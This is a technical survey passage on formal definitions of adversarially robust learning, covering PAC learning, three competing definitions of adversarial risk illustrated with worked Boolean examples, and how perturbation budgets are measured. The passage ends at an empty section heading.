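# Formal definitions of robust learning against bounded perturbations: adversarial risk, budgets and computationally limited attackers

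## Classification, PAC learning and attacks on test inputs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, or medical scans into healthy and diseased. Adversarially robust learning is the study of classifiers that stay correct when somebody makes small, deliberate changes to those inputs. Researchers define this formally in several ways, and a theorem that holds under one definition can fail under another. All the definitions build on an older theory in which a program learns from examples and nobody interferes.

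### Learning without an attacker

An *instance* x is a single input. In much of the theory it is a string of n bits, and each bit might record whether an email contains a particular word. The *label* is the category, 0 or 1. The *concept* c is the function that gives every instance its true label, and the *hypothesis* h is the classifier that the learner produces. Instances arrive at random from a *data distribution* D, which the learner does not know. The learner sees a training sample of m instances, each an independent draw from D, together with their true labels. Then h faces new instances from the same D, and its *ordinary risk* is the probability that it gets one wrong:

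Risk(h, c) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)], for x drawn from D.

No learner can guarantee zero risk. A finite sample may miss rare kinds of instance, and occasionally a sample will be badly unrepresentative. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, allowed for both problems in the criterion of success. The modern criterion has an accuracy parameter ε for the rare instances and a confidence parameter δ for the unrepresentative samples. A learner is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, for a class of concepts if it outputs a hypothesis of risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution D and whichever concept in the class is the true one. Valiant's original version used one parameter for both. It also required the learner to run quickly, and the learned program could miss some positive examples but could never accept a negative one.

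A short calculation shows why a modest sample can be enough. Suppose that the class has N members, that c is one of them, and that the learner outputs any member that agrees with the whole sample. A hypothesis with risk above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The class holds at most N such bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives the sample is at most N·e^(−εm). This falls to δ once

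m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

One example is the class of *monotone conjunctions* over 20 bits, which are rules such as "label 1 if bits 2, 5 and 11 are all 1". There are 2^20 of them, one for each set of bits. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 370 examples, although there are more than a million possible instances.

The calculation assumes that some hypothesis in the class has zero risk. This is the *realizable* setting. In the *agnostic* setting, there may be no such hypothesis, perhaps because the labels are noisy or the class is too simple for the task. The learner only has to come within ε of the lowest risk achievable in the class.

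When a class has infinitely many hypotheses, the usual substitute for counting them is the *VC dimension* d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class *shatters* a set of points if its members can produce every possible labelling of those points, and d is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, intervals on the number line label the points inside them 1 and the points outside 0. They can produce all four labellings of two points, by covering both, either one or neither. With three points, no interval can cover the outer two and leave out the middle one, so d = 2 even though there are infinitely many intervals. For monotone conjunctions over n bits, d = n.

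The VC dimension fixes how many examples a learner needs. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, proved that in the realizable setting the number is of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where "of order" means up to a constant factor. The lower bound was already decades old. One part of it is that no learner can manage with fewer than ((1 − ε)/ε)·ln(1/δ) examples, which for the 20-bit conjunctions above comes to 88, against the 370 that suffice. On the other side, theorists had long known that picking any hypothesis in the class that fits the sample costs at most an extra factor of log(1/ε) on the d term. Hanneke removed that factor by training many hypotheses on overlapping parts of the sample and taking a majority vote. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, later showed that bagging, a textbook method from 1996 that votes over random resamples of the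 data, does equally well. In the agnostic setting the ε in the denominator becomes ε², as Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, recall before they turn to learning under attack. At ε = 0.05 that multiplies the bound by 20.

A majority vote of functions from a class may fall outside that class. For example, two of the intervals [0, 4], [0, 1] and [3, 4] cover each point in [0, 1] and [3, 4], but only one covers the points between 1 and 3, so their majority vote is not an interval. A *proper* learner must output a member of the given class, while an *improper* learner may output any function. In realizable learning without an attacker, the difference is small because a proper learner loses at most the logarithmic factor.

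### Changing the test input

The PAC guarantee covers new instances only if they come from D, as the training sample did, and spammers have no reason to draw their messages from D. Suppose that an email is spam exactly when it contains two particular words, so that c(x) = 1 when the first two bits of x are both 1. Half of all mail is spam, and 98 per cent of the spam also contains a third word. A learner might choose the hypothesis that an email is spam when it contains all three words. This hypothesis has an ordinary risk of 1 per cent, because it misses 2 per cent of spam and makes no mistakes on legitimate mail, which meets the PAC criterion with ε = 0.01.

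Suppose the spammer can change one bit of each message before the filter sees it. The string 11100 becomes 11000. The message is still spam, because its first two bits have not changed, but h passes it. The same edit works on every message that h would have blocked, so all the spam gets through and the error rate rises from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. The two strings differ in one position, so their *Hamming distance* is 1. The attacker's *budget* b is the largest distance that the attacker may move an input.

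*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) distinguishes this kind of attack, called *evasion*, from *poisoning*, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. A poisoner might send spam full of everyday words, hoping that the victim's filter will train on it and start to block legitimate mail. In evasion, the attacker leaves the training data alone and acts only after the classifier has been trained. The theory of bounded perturbations is mainly about evasion.

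The subject grew out of spam filtering. Biggio and Roli date its first paper to 2004, when Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who knows the classifier completely and is penalised for every change to a message. A year later Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of complete knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to get past it. Most of the attention came after December 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made changes to photographs that people could hardly see and caused a leading image classifier to label every picture in a varied set as an ostrich. They named such inputs *adversarial examples*. Many later papers treat this as the start of the field, a view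 that Biggio and Roli set out to correct by pointing to the previous decade of work.

### Existing and being found

Most formal definitions of robustness depend on whether an adversarial example exists. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) compares three definitions of *adversarial risk*, the probability that an attack within the budget succeeds on a random test input. All three use the words "there exists", so an instance x counts against the classifier if even one permitted replacement x' fools it, whether or not anyone could find x'.

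An input that fools h can exist but be very hard to find. If x has 300 bits and the attacker may flip 30 of them, there are more than 10^41 strings to choose from. If only one of them fools h, the definition still counts x as a failure, but an attacker who tries strings at random has almost no chance of finding it.

Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image rarely hits. One of their small networks for classifying handwritten digits made no errors when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. When they used optimisation to search for harmful changes, an average distortion of 0.058 was enough to make the same network misclassify every image.

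An attack's success depends on what the attacker knows about the classifier as well as on the search method. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two filters on half a million Hotmail messages and then padded spam with words typical of legitimate mail. Adding random dictionary words made the messages look more like spam. An attacker who guessed good words by comparing public collections of ordinary text with public collections of spam could get half of the blocked spam past either filter with 150 added words or fewer. An attacker who could also send test messages to the same filters and see which ones were blocked needed only 30 words.

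Even with full knowledge, the search can be hard. Dalvi and colleagues showed that finding the lowest-cost successful edit against their filter is NP-hard, so no fast exact method is known, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. But they also gave a fast method that gets as close to the lowest cost as the attacker likes, so this hardness gives the filter little protection. A proof that attacks are hard to find must therefore rule out good approximations too.

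### Polynomial time, oracles and negligible chances

To reason about what an attacker can find, theorists must distinguish feasible from infeasible computation. They usually call a computation feasible if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n is about 10^30. This definition does not depend on the details of the computer. It is crude, though, since an algorithm that takes n^50 steps counts as feasible but is useless.

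Learners also have limited computing power, which the sample bounds above ignore. Valiant pointed out that some cryptographic functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn. For example, the label could be one output bit of a cipher with a 128-bit key. There are at most 2^128 such functions, so by the earlier formula, 1,867 examples are enough, at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, for any key that fits them to be a good hypothesis. But if the cipher is secure, no polynomial-time learner can find such a key or any other good approximation.

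*Oracle access* to a function means being able to get its value on any chosen input without seeing how it works. Lowd and Meek's spammer had oracle access to the filter through test messages. Valiant gave some learners a routine called ORACLE, which reports whether a chosen input is a positive example. Each query takes at least one step, so a polynomial-time attacker can make only polynomially many. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) note that a learner may need an oracle even to measure its own adversarial risk, because when an attack's success depends on the true label of the changed input x', the training sample usually doesn't contain that label.

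A probability is *negligible* if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n. For example, 2^(−n) is negligible, but 1/n^10 is not. This definition suits polynomial-time attackers because a negligible chance of success per attempt remains negligible after polynomially many attempts. If the chance per attempt is 1/n^10, an attacker would probably succeed within about n^10 independent attempts, which is a polynomial number.

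### What a definition has to settle

A formal definition of robust learning involves four choices. The first is the *success condition*, which can count an attack as successful when h(x') differs from the true label of x', from the true label of the original x, or from h(x). The second is the attacker's *budget* b, including its size and the distance measure used to define it. When b = 0, the attacker can change nothing, so adversarial risk equals ordinary risk under either condition that uses true labels. The third is the *learner's guarantee*, which specifies how low the learner must bring the adversarial risk, for which distributions, and from how many examples. The fourth is the *attacker's computing power*, meaning whether a harmful x' only has to exist or a polynomial-time attacker must be able to find it.

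## What counts as a successful attack: three definitions of adversarial risk

Definitions of a successful attack differ in whether they compare the classifier's output h(x') with c(x'), c(x) or h(x). Diochnos and colleagues sorted the definitions they found in the literature by this choice.

### The three comparisons

*Error-region risk* is the probability that the attacker can move a random input x to a point that the classifier labels wrongly:

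ER_b(h, c) = Pr[some x' within distance b of x has h(x') ≠ c(x')].

The name comes from the error region, the set of all inputs on which h and c disagree. Diochnos and colleagues found this definition implicit in Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 study of inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and adopted it as their default. Gourdeau and colleagues also use it, but call it *exact-in-the-ball* risk because h must match c exactly throughout the ball of radius b around x. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023), Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues call it the true label loss.

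*Corrupted-instance risk* keeps the label of the original input as the standard:

CI_b(h, c) = Pr[some x' within distance b of x has h(x') ≠ c(x)].

Here x' is a corrupted copy of x, and the classifier has to recover the label of the original. This risk is also called *constant-in-the-ball* risk, stability loss or robust risk. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) traces the idea of corrupted inputs to 2015 work by Feige and colleagues. The definition became standard in practice through the 2018 work of Madry and colleagues, who trained networks to keep the original label under the worst perturbation within the budget. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes Madry's version as the most widely used among researchers. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational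 Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) also compares h(x') with the original label when it introduces attackers with limited computing power.

*Prediction-change risk* leaves out the true labels altogether:

PC_b(h) = Pr[some x' within distance b of x has h(x') ≠ h(x)].

Szegedy and colleagues defined robustness this way, as the smallest change that flips the network's output, and much later work did the same. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), from the same group as the taxonomy, gives the definition in full. Most certified robustness also uses this definition, with a developer proving that a prediction stays the same everywhere within some radius of the input. Balcan and colleagues point out that this does not prove the prediction is correct.

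In a *targeted* attack, the attacker also wants one particular wrong label, as when Szegedy and colleagues altered pictures so that a classifier labelled them all "ostrich". With only two labels there is just one wrong answer, so the distinction matters mainly for classifiers with many categories.

### When the definitions agree

The three risks are equal when two assumptions both hold. *Initial correctness* means that h labels the original input correctly, so h(x) = c(x). This makes the corrupted-instance and prediction-change conditions the same. *Truth proximity* means that small changes don't alter the true label, so c(x') = c(x) for every x' within the budget. This makes the error-region and corrupted-instance conditions the same.

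If an assumption fails only on some inputs, the difference between the risks is still bounded. The corrupted-instance and prediction-change conditions can disagree only at an input that h already gets wrong, so those two risks differ by at most the ordinary risk. The error-region and corrupted-instance conditions can disagree only at an input whose true label changes somewhere within the budget, so those risks differ by at most the probability of drawing such an input. A better learner can lower the first bound but not the second, which depends only on c, the distribution and the budget.

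### A perfect classifier under attack

Suppose the learner finds the true concept, so that h = c. The error region is then empty, so the error-region risk is zero at every budget. But the corrupted-instance and prediction-change risks both equal the probability that some perturbation within the budget changes the true label, and this probability may be large.

Parity functions are the extreme case. Let c(x) be 1 when an odd number of the bits x1, x2 and x3 are 1, and 0 otherwise. Flipping any one of these bits changes the label, so every input has a neighbour with the other label. As Gourdeau and colleagues observe, even a classifier identical to c therefore has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 at budget 1, under any distribution. A classifier that always outputs 0 does better under the uniform distribution. It is wrong on half of all inputs, and no perturbation changes its output, so its risk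 is 1/2 at every budget.

Gourdeau proves that the same thing happens with monotone conjunctions. If c is the AND of k bits and the inputs are uniformly random, c outputs 1 for one of the 2^k patterns of those bits, and k other patterns are one flip away from it. The corrupted-instance risk of c against itself at budget 1 is therefore (k + 1)/2^k, while the constant 0 has a risk of 1/2^k. For k = 2, these risks are 3/4 and 1/4. Once the budget covers the whole space, a constant function always minimises corrupted-instance risk, but c still minimises error-region risk.

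Constant classifiers are an even bigger problem for prediction-change risk, because their risk is always zero. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) rejects treating consistency alone as robustness for this reason. A classifier that always predicts the same class is completely consistent, but its accuracy may be no better than one over the number of classes. Anyone who uses prediction-change risk therefore needs a separate requirement for accuracy.

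Corrupted-instance risk can be lower than error-region risk, so it is not always the more demanding measure. Suppose the distribution always produces the string 000, c(x) is the first bit of x, and h always outputs 0. If the attacker can flip one bit, h still outputs 0, which is the true label of 000, so the corrupted-instance risk is 0. But flipping the first bit gives 100, whose true label is 1. Since h labels it 0, the error-region risk is 1.

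### Measuring the risk, and the case for each definition

To estimate prediction-change risk, an evaluator needs only the classifier and some unlabelled inputs. Corrupted-instance risk also requires the label of each original input, which any labelled sample contains. Its definition needs only a joint distribution of inputs and labels, not a function c, so it also applies in the agnostic setting. Error-region risk requires the true label of every candidate x', for which the evaluator may need an oracle. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) sets out all three definitions and uses corrupted-instance risk, noting that error-region risk is typically not measurable.

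For bit strings, an oracle for c is enough to compute the two risks that use true labels. For real-valued inputs, every ball contains infinitely many points, and Gourdeau and colleagues consider it unclear how to compute either one without further assumptions about h and c. Diochnos and colleagues reply that defining a risk is a separate question from estimating it. Where truth proximity is plausible, one can measure corrupted-instance risk as a proxy for error-region risk.

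The better definition also depends on what the attacker wants. In the spam filter described earlier, a message is spam when its first two bits are 1, and h blocks it only if the third bit is also 1. Suppose a spammer deletes one of the two spam words, changing 11100 to 01100. The message is no longer spam and the filter correctly lets it through, but the corrupted-instance definition counts this as a successful attack. If the spammer instead starts from a legitimate message, 10000, and adds the second spam word to make 11000, the new message is spam and gets through. The error-region definition counts this as a success, but the corrupted-instance definition does not, because the original message was legitimate. A spammer wants to get spam through, so the error-region definition fits a spam filter better.

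The corrupted-instance definition is more natural when the label describes something other than the input itself. For example, a car's camera may photograph a stop sign that somebody has put stickers on. The stickers may make the photograph ambiguous, but there is still a stop sign at the junction, so the car should stop.

Gourdeau suggests choosing a definition by how far apart the classes are. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, boats and dogs look very different, so truth proximity seems safe. But in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8.

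Truth proximity can fail on CIFAR-10 too. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that kept the original label on 73.71 per cent of 10,000 test images when a standard set of attacks could change every pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. The attacks succeeded on the other 2,629 images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to label those attacked images. The team classed 727 of them as invalid, because at most one of the four labellers had given the original label and no human had given it with high confidence. For 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the humans gave the same label as the network. The attack had apparently changed which object the image showed, so under the error-region definition the network arguably classified those images correctly.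 Leaving out all the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49 per cent.

The panel consisted of only three colleagues, and the result may not apply to every network. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked a network trained to be robust, whereas the earlier experiments they cite used images made by attacking ordinary networks. Those images fooled people only when they had little time to look.

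### A stricter condition

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, argued that a perturbation which changes the true label should not count as adversarial at all. In their definition an attack succeeds only if three things hold:

h(x) = c(x), c(x') = c(x) and h(x') ≠ c(x).

In their work, c is a "base classifier", such as human vision. An input that h gets wrong before any attack counts towards ordinary risk only. This strict risk never exceeds error-region risk or corrupted-instance risk, because any attack that meets the strict condition also meets the other two.

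Suggala and colleagues wanted to explain away an apparent conflict between robustness and accuracy. They studied a learner that minimises ordinary risk plus λ times strict adversarial risk, where λ is a chosen weight. A *Bayes optimal* classifier predicts the likelier label for every input, so its ordinary risk is as low as possible. They proved that if the base classifier is Bayes optimal, every minimiser of the sum is Bayes optimal too, whatever the value of λ. This is because the base classifier has the lowest possible ordinary risk and no strict risk against itself, so any classifier with the same sum must also have the lowest ordinary risk.

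The theorem fails without the requirement that c(x') = c(x). One counterexample is c = x1 AND x2, with uniformly random bits and a budget of 1. For h = c, the ordinary risk is 0, but the attacker can cause a failure on 3/4 of inputs. The classifier that always outputs 0 has an ordinary risk of 1/4, and attacks add nothing to it, so it has the lower total when λ exceeds 1/3. Suggala and colleagues showed that the requirement is unnecessary if truth proximity holds with probability 1.

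In the spam filter example, the strict condition fails to count an attack in which a spammer adds a word to a legitimate message, because that edit changes the true label.

### A worked example

The definitions can give very different risks for the same classifier. Let the inputs be uniformly random bits, let c = x1 AND x2, and let h = x1 AND x2 AND … AND x10. Only the first ten bits matter, and their 1,024 patterns are equally likely, so we can compute each risk by counting patterns.

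With no attack, h is wrong when the first two bits are both 1 and at least one of the next eight is 0. There are 255 such patterns, so the ordinary risk is 255/1024. At budget 0, error-region and corrupted-instance risk both equal this value, while prediction-change risk is 0.

For error-region risk at budget 1, the attacker can succeed on two more kinds of pattern. The pattern of ten 1s becomes an error if the attacker turns off any of the last eight bits. A pattern with exactly one 0 in the first two bits and at least one 0 in the last eight becomes an error if the attacker turns on the 0 in the first two. There are 2 × 255 = 510 such patterns, so the total is 255 + 1 + 510 = 766. At budget 2, the attacker can also succeed on the two patterns whose only 0 is in the first two bits, by turning that bit on and turning off one of the last eight. The attacker can also turn on both of the first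 two bits in the 255 patterns that start with two 0s and have another 0 later. This brings the total to 1,023. The only pattern left is 0011111111, which needs three changes.

For corrupted-instance risk, an attacker with at least one flip allowed succeeds on all 256 patterns with true label 1, because h is already wrong on 255 of them and one flip makes it wrong on the other. When the true label is 0, the attacker has to make h output 1, which means changing every 0 among the ten bits to 1. At budget 1 this is possible for only two patterns, those whose only 0 is in one of the first two places, so the total is 258. Budget 2 adds the patterns with exactly two 0s, at least one of them in the first two places. There are 45 ways to place two 0s among ten bits, and 28 of these put both among the last eight, so this adds 17 patterns and the total is 275.

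For prediction-change risk, the pattern of ten 1s again takes one flip, and for every other pattern the attacker must flip all the 0s to 1s. The attack therefore succeeds on 1 + 10 = 11 patterns at budget 1 and 11 + 45 = 56 at budget 2.

Under the strict condition of Suggala and colleagues, hardly any attacks count as successful here. Every input in the error region has true label 1, so the attacker must start from an input with true label 1 that h labels correctly, and only the pattern of ten 1s meets both requirements.

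| Budget | Error-region | Corrupted-instance | Prediction-change | Strict condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 255/1024 (0.249) | 255/1024 (0.249) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 766/1024 (0.748) | 258/1024 (0.252) | 11/1024 (0.011) | 1/1024 (0.001) |
| 2 | 1023/1024 (0.999) | 275/1024 (0.269) | 56/1024 (0.055) | 1/1024 (0.001) |

The hypothesis h outputs 0 on nearly every input, and its output is hard to change, so its prediction-change risk is low. The true label is much easier to change. With two flips, the attacker can nearly always reach an input whose true label is 1 but on which h still outputs 0.

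### Monotone conjunctions in general

Diochnos and colleagues worked out these risks for any pair of monotone conjunctions under uniformly random bits. Write |h| and |c| for the number of variables in each. For any budget b of at least 1, prediction-change risk depends only on |h|:

PC_b(h) = 2^(−|h|) · [C(|h|, 0) + C(|h|, 1) + … + C(|h|, b)],

where C(p, q) is the number of ways to choose q things from p.

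The formula for corrupted-instance risk also involves w, the number of variables in h but not in c, and u, the number in c but not in h. For budgets from 1 to w − 1 it is

CI_b(h, c) = 2^(−|c|) + 2^(−|h|) · [S(|h|) − 2^(−u) · S(w)],

where S(p) = C(p, 0) + … + C(p, b). In the example above, with b = 2, this gives (256 + 56 − 37)/1024, which is 275/1024 again. From budget w upwards the corrupted-instance and prediction-change risks are identical.

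For error-region risk the theorem gives lower bounds. If h and c share m variables and the budget b is at most m/2, the risk is at least the ordinary risk times (C(m, 0) + … + C(m, b)). In the example this gives 765/1024 at budget 1, which is 1/1024 below the true value. The bounds for larger budgets are much weaker, and at budget 2 the theorem guarantees a risk of only 1/8. As long as h ≠ c, the theorem also shows that error-region risk reaches 1 at a budget of one more than the smaller of |h| and |c|. Corrupted-instance and prediction-change risk reach 1 only when the budget is about |h|. In the example, error-region risk reaches 1 at 3 flips, and the other two reach it at 10.

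The average number of flips an attacker needs follows the same pattern. In the example, it is about 1.0 to reach the error region, 4.0 to make the prediction differ from the original label and 5.0 to change the prediction.

This matters only if learners produce such lopsided hypotheses, and one standard algorithm, FIND-S, does. It starts with the conjunction of all the variables and drops each variable that is 0 in some positive example. Diochnos and colleagues ran it on 100-bit strings with 7,232 training examples, enough for the PAC guarantee with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. They tried 30 target sizes, with 500 runs for each, and measured the average number of flips on 10,000 fresh inputs per run.

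When the target had 20 or more variables, a random string was positive with probability at most one in a million. The sample almost never contained a positive example, so FIND-S returned the full conjunction of 100 variables. This hypothesis had an average error below 0.0001. Changing its prediction, or making the prediction differ from the original label, took about 50 flips on average. Reaching the error region took only about half as many flips as the target had variables, so around 10 for a target of 20. For targets of up to eight variables, FIND-S found c exactly, so no number of flips could reach the error region.

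The *swapping algorithm* comes from Valiant's work on evolution as a form of learning. It adds, drops or swaps one variable at a time and prefers changes that improve accuracy on a sample. At this accuracy it never needs more than eight variables. It identifies shorter targets exactly, and for longer ones it returns a conjunction of eight. The hypothesis is then never longer than the target. All three measures were nearly equal for targets of 20 to 99 variables and differed slightly for targets of 9 to 19. The choice of definition therefore matters very little for this learner, although it matters a great deal for the other one, which learns the same concepts from the same distribution.

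### Revisions since 2020

Later authors have mostly looked for a condition that can be measured and does not penalise a perfect classifier. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, object to using the same budget for every input. They show that a budget only slightly too large for the data can make the most robust classifier and the most accurate one disagree on half of all inputs. In their *adaptive robust loss*, h fails at x if it mislabels x, or if its output changes somewhere inside the largest ball around x on which the Bayes optimal classifier is constant. Under this condition the hypothesis in the worked example has a risk of 255/1024, the same as its ordinary risk, because its output never changes before the true label does. The size of the ball is unknown in practice, so Chowdhury and Urner estimate it from the distance to the nearest training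 example with a different label. If the radius is half that distance, balls with different labels cannot overlap.

Pang and colleagues extend the error-region idea to classifiers that output probabilities. The usual training objective penalises the network when its probabilities at x' differ from the true label probabilities at x. Their version compares them with the true probabilities at x' instead, so a perfect model has zero error. Those true probabilities are unknown for real images, but if the error is measured with a distance metric, the new error differs from the usual one by at most a constant C, the average over inputs of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. A developer can therefore train on the usual error, but reducing it too far can increase the new one. In a one-dimensional test where C was about 0.12, the new error fell until the usual error reached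 roughly that value, then rose as the usual error kept falling.

Balcan and colleagues add the condition that an attacker must have a motive. A loan applicant who deserves approval has no reason to alter the application, so only applicants with true label 0 count as attackers. Balcan and colleagues also show that the success condition changes what a learner can guarantee about a single prediction. Suppose the true concept belongs to a known class. Under the error-region condition, the learner can guarantee its label at a point whenever all concepts in the class that fit the sample agree there. To guarantee the label of the original input, it needs those concepts to agree on a single label throughout a ball around the point.

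Several recent definitions follow Suggala and colleagues in requiring that the true label stay the same, but they differ on inputs that h already misclassifies. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires h to classify x correctly. It also allows a third true label for nonsensical inputs and excludes them, which would rule out the images in which Bartoldson and colleagues' labellers could see no clear object. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts an input that h gets wrong as adversarial even without a perturbation. In the worked example, at budget 1, the risk is 1/1024 under the textbook's rule and 256/1024 under the other. *SoK* (2024) does not require an original input. It counts any input that somebody crafted to make the model answer incorrectly as adversarial, and judges the answer against that input's own true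 label.

When inputs are continuous, the set of attackable inputs for some classifiers may be so irregular that it has no well-defined probability, which leaves the risk undefined. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) gives conditions under which the risk is well defined and several formal versions of it are equal.

None of these proposals seems to have replaced the corrupted-instance condition in practice. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still defines an adversarial example by comparing the network's output with the original input's label, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) presents the same three definitions as the 2018 taxonomy.

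## The perturbation budget and what an unbounded attacker can do with it

Only ten bits mattered in the worked example above, so flipping one or two could change the risk a lot. Photographs and messages have thousands of coordinates. What an attacker can do to them depends on how the budget measures distance and how many inputs it allows the attacker to reach.

### Balls and norms

The usual way to limit an attacker is to choose a distance measure and allow any x' within distance b of x. The set of these inputs is called the *ball* of radius b around x. For strings of bits, the natural choice is Hamming distance. For real-valued inputs, such as pixel brightness, researchers mostly use *norms*. The l-infinity distance between two inputs is the largest change to any single coordinate. The l2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

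These distances permit very different attacks. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) uses typical l-infinity budgets of 8/255 for these photographs and 0.3 for MNIST digits. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can brighten the whole photograph slightly, which changes all 3,072 numbers, but cannot turn a white pixel black. A Hamming budget of 3 lets the attacker turn that pixel black by changing its three colour values, but is too small for brightening the whole photograph. In l2 distance the brightening measures 1.74 and the pixel change 1.73, so an l2 budget of 1.74 allows both.

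### Perturbation maps

Some attacks do not fit a ball in any metric. For example, a spammer may be able to add words to a message but not remove the ones that advertise the product. Distance is the same in both directions, so a ball that allows adding a word also allows removing it.

A *perturbation map* U avoids this by assigning each input x a set U(x) of inputs that the attacker may substitute for it. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) requires only that U(x) is never empty. A ball is the special case in which U(x) is the set of all inputs within distance b of x. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2022) instead describes the attacker by a set of functions, where one function might add a particular pattern to an image, and shows that the two descriptions are equivalent.

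In an older model, U(x) is small. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, trace it to work by Feige and colleagues in which the attacker picks one of "a few" corrupted versions of x. The best known bounds on the number of training examples used to depend on the size of U(x). If no U(x) has more than k members and the class has VC dimension d, a bound by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour is of order d·log(k)/ε in the realizable setting, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Montasser removed the log(k) with an improper learner that takes a majority vote.

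### How many inputs a budget allows

A Hamming ball of radius b in the space of n-bit strings contains

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, b)

strings, because there are C(n, i) ways to choose which i bits to flip. For n = 1,000, this gives 1,001 strings at b = 1, about 500,000 at b = 2 and 167 million at b = 3. At b = 10 there are about 2.7 × 10^23. An attacker who tested a billion strings a second would need more than eight million years to try them all. The log(k) in the earlier sample bound grows much more slowly, and for this ball it is only about 54. The ball is also a minute part of the whole space, since it holds less than one in 10^277 of all 1,000-bit strings.

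An *unbounded attacker* has no limit on computing time and knows the hypothesis, the concept and the distribution completely. If any string in the ball fools h, this attacker finds it. The risks defined in the previous section all assume such an attacker.

Hamming distance also works for text if each position holds a word or a *token*, the fragment of text that a language model reads as one unit. The distance then counts substitutions. A new token can be anything in the vocabulary, so two substitutions in a 100-token message with a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 12 trillion variants, compared with about 5,000 for two flips among 100 bits. Inserting one token at the start shifts all the others and may count as a change in nearly every position. But if a filter records only whether each word occurs, adding 30 words to a message flips at most 30 of its bits. A small Hamming budget also doesn't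 guarantee truth proximity in text, since replacing "good" with "bad" in a review takes one substitution and may reverse its true label.

### A limit on every input or on the average

A budget can limit the change to each input, or only the average change over random inputs. With an average budget, the attacker can make smaller changes to easy inputs and larger changes to hard ones.

The worked example in the previous section shows the difference between limiting flips per input and limiting the average. In that example, c = x1 AND x2, and h is the conjunction of ten bits. Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns, 255 are already errors, 511 are one flip from an error, 257 are two flips away and one is three flips away. An attacker limited to one flip per input succeeds on 74.8 per cent of inputs. But the average distance to an error is (511 + 2 × 257 + 3)/1,024, or about 1.004 flips, so an attacker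 with that average budget can succeed on every input.

That average distance from a random input to the nearest successful x' is the classifier's *robustness*. Adversarial risk measures how often attacks succeed within a fixed budget, while robustness measures the average distance needed when every attack must succeed. When h = c, error-region robustness is infinite.

If the risk is known at every budget, robustness follows from it. Diochnos and colleagues prove that, for bit strings,

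Rob = (1 − Risk_0) + (1 − Risk_1) + (1 − Risk_2) + …

An attacker with a budget of 0, 1 or 2 cannot move an input at distance 3 into the error region, so that input contributes to three terms of the sum. In the example, the terms are 769/1,024, 258/1,024 and 1/1,024, which again add up to 1.004.

Robustness alone does not determine the risk at a particular budget. One classifier might have every input 10 flips from an error, while a second has 90 per cent of inputs one flip away and the rest 91 flips away. Both have a robustness of 10, but at a budget of 5 the first has a risk of 0 and the second a risk of 0.9. Robustness does give a lower bound on the risk. At most a fraction Rob/(b + 1) of inputs can be more than b flips from an error, since otherwise the average distance would exceed Rob, so Risk_b is at least 1 − Rob/(b + 1).

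An attacker may also want to reach a particular level of risk as cheaply as possible. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* defines *target-error robustness* as the smallest average number of changes that does this. The best strategy is to attack the inputs closest to the error region and leave the others alone. If the risk at budget b is t, the average cost of reaching t is

t·b − (Risk_0 + Risk_1 + … + Risk_(b−1)).

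In the example, the risk at budget 1 is 766/1,024. Reaching it takes an average of (766 − 255)/1,024, or about half a flip per input. Most of the successful attacks need one flip, but the attacker makes no flips on inputs that h already gets wrong or that are too far away for one flip to cause an error.

### Ignoring a small fraction of perturbations

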